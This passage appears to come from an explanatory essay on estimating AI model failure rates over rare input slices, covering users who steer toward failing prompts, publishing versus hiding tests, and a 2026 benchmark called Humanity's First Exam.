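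Li and colleagues tried the method on data about 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold. Four prediction models had similar errors on average, but over the worst 5% of patients their errors were up to six times as large.

Another test compared four models that classify satellite images by land use. On images up to 2013, the models were about equally accurate. One called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the best worst-case estimates. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. For images from Africa, the region where all the models did worst, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. Those estimates identified the better model without using any of the later images, which is encouraging, but the later images differed because of ordinary drift, not because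 anyone chose them to make the models fail.

### How many inputs a rare slice needs

The 3/n limit for failed attacks also applies to slices. If a model passes on all 300 random inputs from a slice, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate there is about 1%. Getting 300 inputs from a slice that makes up 1% of traffic requires a random sample of traffic with about 30,000 inputs, or about 3 million if the slice makes up 0.01%.

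Discovering that a slice is very unsafe takes much less data than showing that one is fairly safe. At a failure rate of 20%, 14 inputs have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure, and a random sample of 1,400 would contain about 14 from the weak slice. A developer with a small budget could therefore try a few inputs from many slices first, then spend the rest of the budget on slices where something failed.

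The developer can reduce the grading by sorting inputs into slices first. Getting 300 outputs from the 1% slice still requires sorting about 30,000 inputs, but a classifier that uses little compute can do that, and the developer needs to grade only the 300. Covering 100 slices this way takes 30,000 graded outputs. For 95% confidence that all 100 upper limits hold at once, each slice needs about 760 graded outputs without a failure, for a total of 76,000.

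*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical prediction models, also reports imprecise results because some patient groups were small and had few of the events the models were meant to predict. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes filling such gaps with synthetic test data. In its experiments, the largest errors in estimated subgroup performance were smaller with synthetic data than with the real test set alone. A language model could similarly write thousands of extra weak-slice inputs, but they might not resemble what users write, and they would be least likely to include the odd wording that an attacker finds by trial and error.

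### When users know the exact prompts

The table assumes that every weak-slice input has the same 20% chance of failing. Suppose instead that one weak-slice prompt in five always causes a failure and the others never do. Steering users learn which prompts cause failures and send only those, until the weak slice again makes up 30% of traffic. The true failure rate is now 29.5%.

The attackers could resend any prompt that had worked, which would raise their success rate from 11.5% to about 57% of attempts. The random test set would still give 0.30%. The separate rates and the predictor would still lead the developer to expect 6.07%, because both average over the whole slice. A live sample would give the right answer, 29.5%, give or take 0.9 points.

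The worst-slice bound would be wrong here, because it requires every input to stay within the limit of k = 30 times its frequency in the test. The prompts that work went from 0.2% of test inputs to 29.4% of traffic, which makes them about 147 times as common. A developer who counted inputs by slice would miss this and conclude that the limit still held, because the slice as a whole is only 30 times as common. One widely shared prompt can exceed any plausible k within days.

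### Publishing weak slices and hiding tests

Publishing the failure rate of each slice puts pressure on the developer to repair the weak ones, but it also shows steering users which slices to choose inputs from. Which effect is larger depends partly on how fast the developer repairs those slices.

Suppose the developer would never fix the weak slice without publication, and steering users would keep sending 2% of traffic. At a million inputs a day, the system would then fail about 6,900 times a day. After publication, the slice grows to 30% of traffic, and failures rise to 60,700 a day until the developer cuts the slice's failure rate from 20% to 1%. Failures then fall to 3,700 a day, even if the slice stays at 30% of traffic. Over a year, publication reduces total failures only if the repair takes less than about three weeks. An evaluator could avoid most of the added failures by telling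 the developer privately and publishing after the repair, but the developer would then be under less pressure to make the repair.

Hiding a test can also change what developers do. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between an evaluator, who wants models to do well on everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. Each knows of some tasks that the other may not. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, improving on any others doesn't raise the developer's score. Unlike memorised test answers, neglect of unlisted tasks would not show up on fresh questions about the listed ones, because the model may really be better at those.

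If the evaluator keeps its tasks private and picks one at random, the developer has to prepare for everything the evaluator *might* test. In the running example, suppose the developer knows about the weak slice and the evaluator does not. Repairing the slice would not raise the score on a public list of tasks, but a private test could still get the developer to repair it, as long as the developer thought the evaluator might know about it.

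This depends on what developers believe, which is hard to check. A developer who is confident that the evaluator has missed the weak slice has no reason to repair it. Truong and colleagues also show that the benefit of secrecy can wear off, because every published result reveals something about what the evaluator tests. If the developer has seen m tasks out of a universe of N, their upper bound on the loss from narrow training is proportional to

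m / (m + N)

With 400 possible tasks and four revealed each round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier.

As a remedy, they propose that the evaluator keep looking for gaps, through audits and reports of failures in use, and shift the test towards those gaps. They simulated this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard knowledge test, and an evaluator who at first knew about only four of eight underlying skills. The loss peaked and then fell when the evaluator made these corrections, but otherwise kept growing. The simulated losses were small, at most about 0.006 on tasks scored from 0 to 1, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

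The worst policy in the simulation was to reveal many tasks and rarely update them, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. They cite HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, which added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers produced hundreds a year. But when tests are private, outsiders cannot easily check whether the questions and grading are good.

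Secrecy doesn't stop users from steering, but it can help indirectly if it leads developers to repair more slices, leaving users fewer to find.

### Humanity's First Exam

A benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 combines several of these ideas. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They sorted errors that users had posted on social media by the skill involved, then wrote new prompts for each skill. Each starting prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

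The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of four prompt versions at least once. Their scores were lower when a family counted only if all 16 answers were right, four for each version (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By that measure, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

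The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try and 92.4% under the stricter rule. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. The results would fit a model that answered 126 of the 136 families perfectly and got about 30% of answers wrong in the other ten. Those ten families would be a weak slice much like the one in the running example, and it can't be detected from the single-try average alone.

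These are error rates on simple questions, not safety failure rates, and few users would gain anything from making a model miscount mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The single-try scores aren't estimates of accuracy in everyday use either, because the researchers chose prompts that some model had already failed. That choice should make the exam harder than ordinary questions. It also tends to overstate how badly the five original models do, since some of their failures will have been bad luck.

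Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam's organisers have published 112 of the prompts and keep 432 private. They are also running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and the winning entries may go into later versions. This is close to the correction Truong and colleagues recommend, with the public searching for gaps.

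Renewing the prompts makes scores harder to compare over time. If each new version replaces prompts that models have mastered with ones they still fail, a model's score will drop even though the model hasn't changed. The organisers could avoid this by scoring old and new prompts separately, using the old ones to track improvement and the new ones to find remaining weaknesses.
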